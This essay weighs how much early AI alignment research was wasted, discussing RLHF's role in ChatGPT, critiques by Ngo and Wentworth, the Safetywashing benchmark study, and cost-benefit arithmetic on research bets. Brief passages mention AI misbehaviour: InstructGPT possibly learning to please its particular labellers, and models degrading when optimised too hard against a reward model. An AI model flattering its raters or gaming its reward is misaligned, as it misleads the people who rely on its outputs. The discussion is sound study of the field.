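Other people dispute how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Christiano claimed that it made little difference to profits. A commenter on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied with a guess that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Ngo also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF training and gave fairly unhinged answers. But he accepted that one of his main pieces of evidence, that the small InstructGPT beat a model a hundred times larger, might be weaker than it looks. The researcher Beth Barnes had pointed out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its labellers' judgements,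 so it may have learned to please those particular people.

A comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that RLHF would probably have been developed even without alignment researchers. John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, was a reinforcement-learning specialist at OpenAI who turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, and the commenter thinks he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. If so, the alignment researchers who developed it first did little harm or good, and even their work on RLHF starts to look wasted if we define wasted work as work nobody would have missed. But Schulman can't be cleanly separated from alignment research, because he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

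Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to supervise very capable AI, replied to Ngo and acknowledged that his own career is at stake in this argument. He agreed that alignment research had made AI more profitable, but thought this was nearly inevitable because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. He asked Ngo to weigh the benefits as well. Current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks also defended RLHF as the right experiment to do before debate, because if researchers had started with debate and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether the debating had helped or only the human judgements.

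Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he put most of this down to luck. He declined to work out whether the benefits had outweighed the harms, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably say what would have happened otherwise. He has therefore not shown that v_D is negative.

One commenter cited *Safetywashing*, a study in which he and his colleagues tested a range of safety benchmarks. They found that scores on about half of them, including some for alignment with human preferences, correlated closely with general capabilities. The correlation supports Ngo's view that the line between alignment and capabilities is blurred. It doesn't show that work on those benchmarks made models more capable, because more capable models may do better on all sorts of tests.

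Another commenter found it implausible that AI, at any given level of capability, is less well aligned than it would be if the safety community had never existed. He distinguished this from the possibility that the community did worse than it would have by following some obvious alternative, such as staying out of the companies. The second comparison is fairer to Ngo's argument, since Ngo is criticising a choice of strategy.

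### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, also criticises the turn to experiments, but he objects that the experiments were too easy. In a 2024 postmortem of the field, he compared most of its work to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easy to see there, when the keys are somewhere else. He thinks the hard problem is aligning a system far more intelligent than any person, and that most researchers instead choose problems on which they can make visible progress. He asks whether a piece of work will still be relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can predict yet.

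Most deep-learning work from before 2020 would probably fail this test, which would put w_D close to 1. Wentworth made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have.

One reply compared alignment research with AI capabilities research. Many language and vision researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress towards real understanding. The commenter thought this view was reasonable, since the networks were shallow in many ways, but wrong to rule out any progress at all. The commenter estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing towards AGI, yet the field advances alarmingly fast. Even the best work can look unpromising at first. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly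 anyone noticed OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size.

The comparison is imperfect because people who built larger networks could watch them get better, whereas nobody can yet test an alignment method on a system far more intelligent than humans. But the 90% figure, though only a guess, gives a baseline for judging the critics' claim. If 90% of the papers are useless in a highly successful field, wasting 67% to 83% of the effort is not a sign of unusual failure.

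Wentworth replied that he worried less about the amount of bad work than about the bad work being what spread. Another commenter thought Wentworth had the history backwards and called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The commenter said that alignment researchers' biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real systems, and that people stayed with theory because it was fun to think about and because giving it up meant admitting they had wasted their time.

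Wentworth and this commenter both think much of the field's work was wasted, but they mean different parts of it. Suppose the commenter puts the waste at 90% for agent theory and 30% for everything else. W is then 54%. If Wentworth reverses those two figures, W is 66%. Someone who accepted both criticisms in full would get 90%, which neither critic would have reason to accept. Critics of the early field often disagree in this way, so their criticisms can't simply be added together.

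### Effort and value

These fractions measure effort, but a few results often produce most of the value of research. Suppose a fraction q of the work produced results worth r times the effort put into them, and the rest produced nothing. The return on all the work is then q × r. If q is 5% and r is 30, the field wasted 95% of its effort and still produced results worth 1.5 times its total effort. It breaks even when r = 1/q, which is 20 here.

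Estimated spending from 2014 to 2019 was about $45 million, including MIRI's spending, the machine-learning grants, and assumed costs for the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. If RLHF's benefit to alignment was worth more than that, it justified everything the field spent, however little the theorems and gridworlds contributed. RLHF's commercial value must be many times $45 million, but donors gave money to improve alignment, so that value doesn't count here.

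The commenter's guess of $10 billion for ChatGPT's effect on capabilities is more than 200 times what the field spent. The figure is for how much ChatGPT sped up AI, not how much harm it did, and RLHF should get only part of the credit. But if the guess is anywhere near right, the value of early alignment research depends mainly on whether RLHF did more good than harm, and hardly at all on what MIRI spent on decision theory. "Wasted" is then a poor description of the field as a whole, because Christiano thinks its most influential result did some good and Ngo thinks it had enormous effects that may have been bad.

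The same reasoning could justify the work on agent theory. Ngo hopes for a theory of agents that would change how people think about intelligence as much as expected-utility theory changed how they think about decisions. If one paper in a hundred led to such a theory, all hundred together would have been worth the effort. So far, though, agent theory has produced no result nearly as influential in practice as RLHF.

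### Whether the bets were unreasonable

Research can also fail without having been a mistake. A project with a 20% chance of returning ten times its cost will fail four times out of five, but it is still an excellent bet because it returns twice its cost on average. If agent theory was a bet of this kind, its supporters should have expected a w_A of 0.8.

Before 2016 the bet was easy to defend, because few people in machine learning expected larger networks to lead to AGI. Yudkowsky later conceded that he had focused on self-improvement, an interesting way for AI to become powerful, and missed the more boring possibility that ordinary scaling would make AI powerful first.

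MIRI's spending was harder to defend after 2016. By then Open Philanthropy's advisers had given their warning about deep learning, and Christiano had published his case for prosaic alignment. MIRI spent about $11.8 million of its $16.2 million, or 73%, over the next three years. Some of that money went to the new programme, which the advisers had not reviewed, but MIRI meant the programme to replace the methods of deep learning, so their warning applied to it too.

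But even Christiano, the field's best-known advocate of change, didn't claim that deep learning would probably lead to AGI. The simplified version of his argument gives prosaic AGI only slightly more than half of the field's effort. From 2017 to 2019, machine learning of all kinds received an estimated 50% to 75%. Prosaic alignment and machine-learning work are not quite the same, but the field seems to have divided its effort roughly as he recommended.

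RLHF also looks like a reasonable bet, even to its main critic. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised an RLHF paper, and another corrected this, saying the paper was a follow-up about summarising text. Yudkowsky had praised it because its researchers foresaw that optimising a model too hard against its reward model would make the results worse, and measured by how much. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" and only looked bad in hindsight.

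Some MIRI researchers instead thought prosaic AGI would be impossible to align. The success of deep learning doesn't refute them, because they could be right even if such systems can be built. Today's chatbots don't settle the question either, since they are still much weaker than the systems those researchers had in mind.
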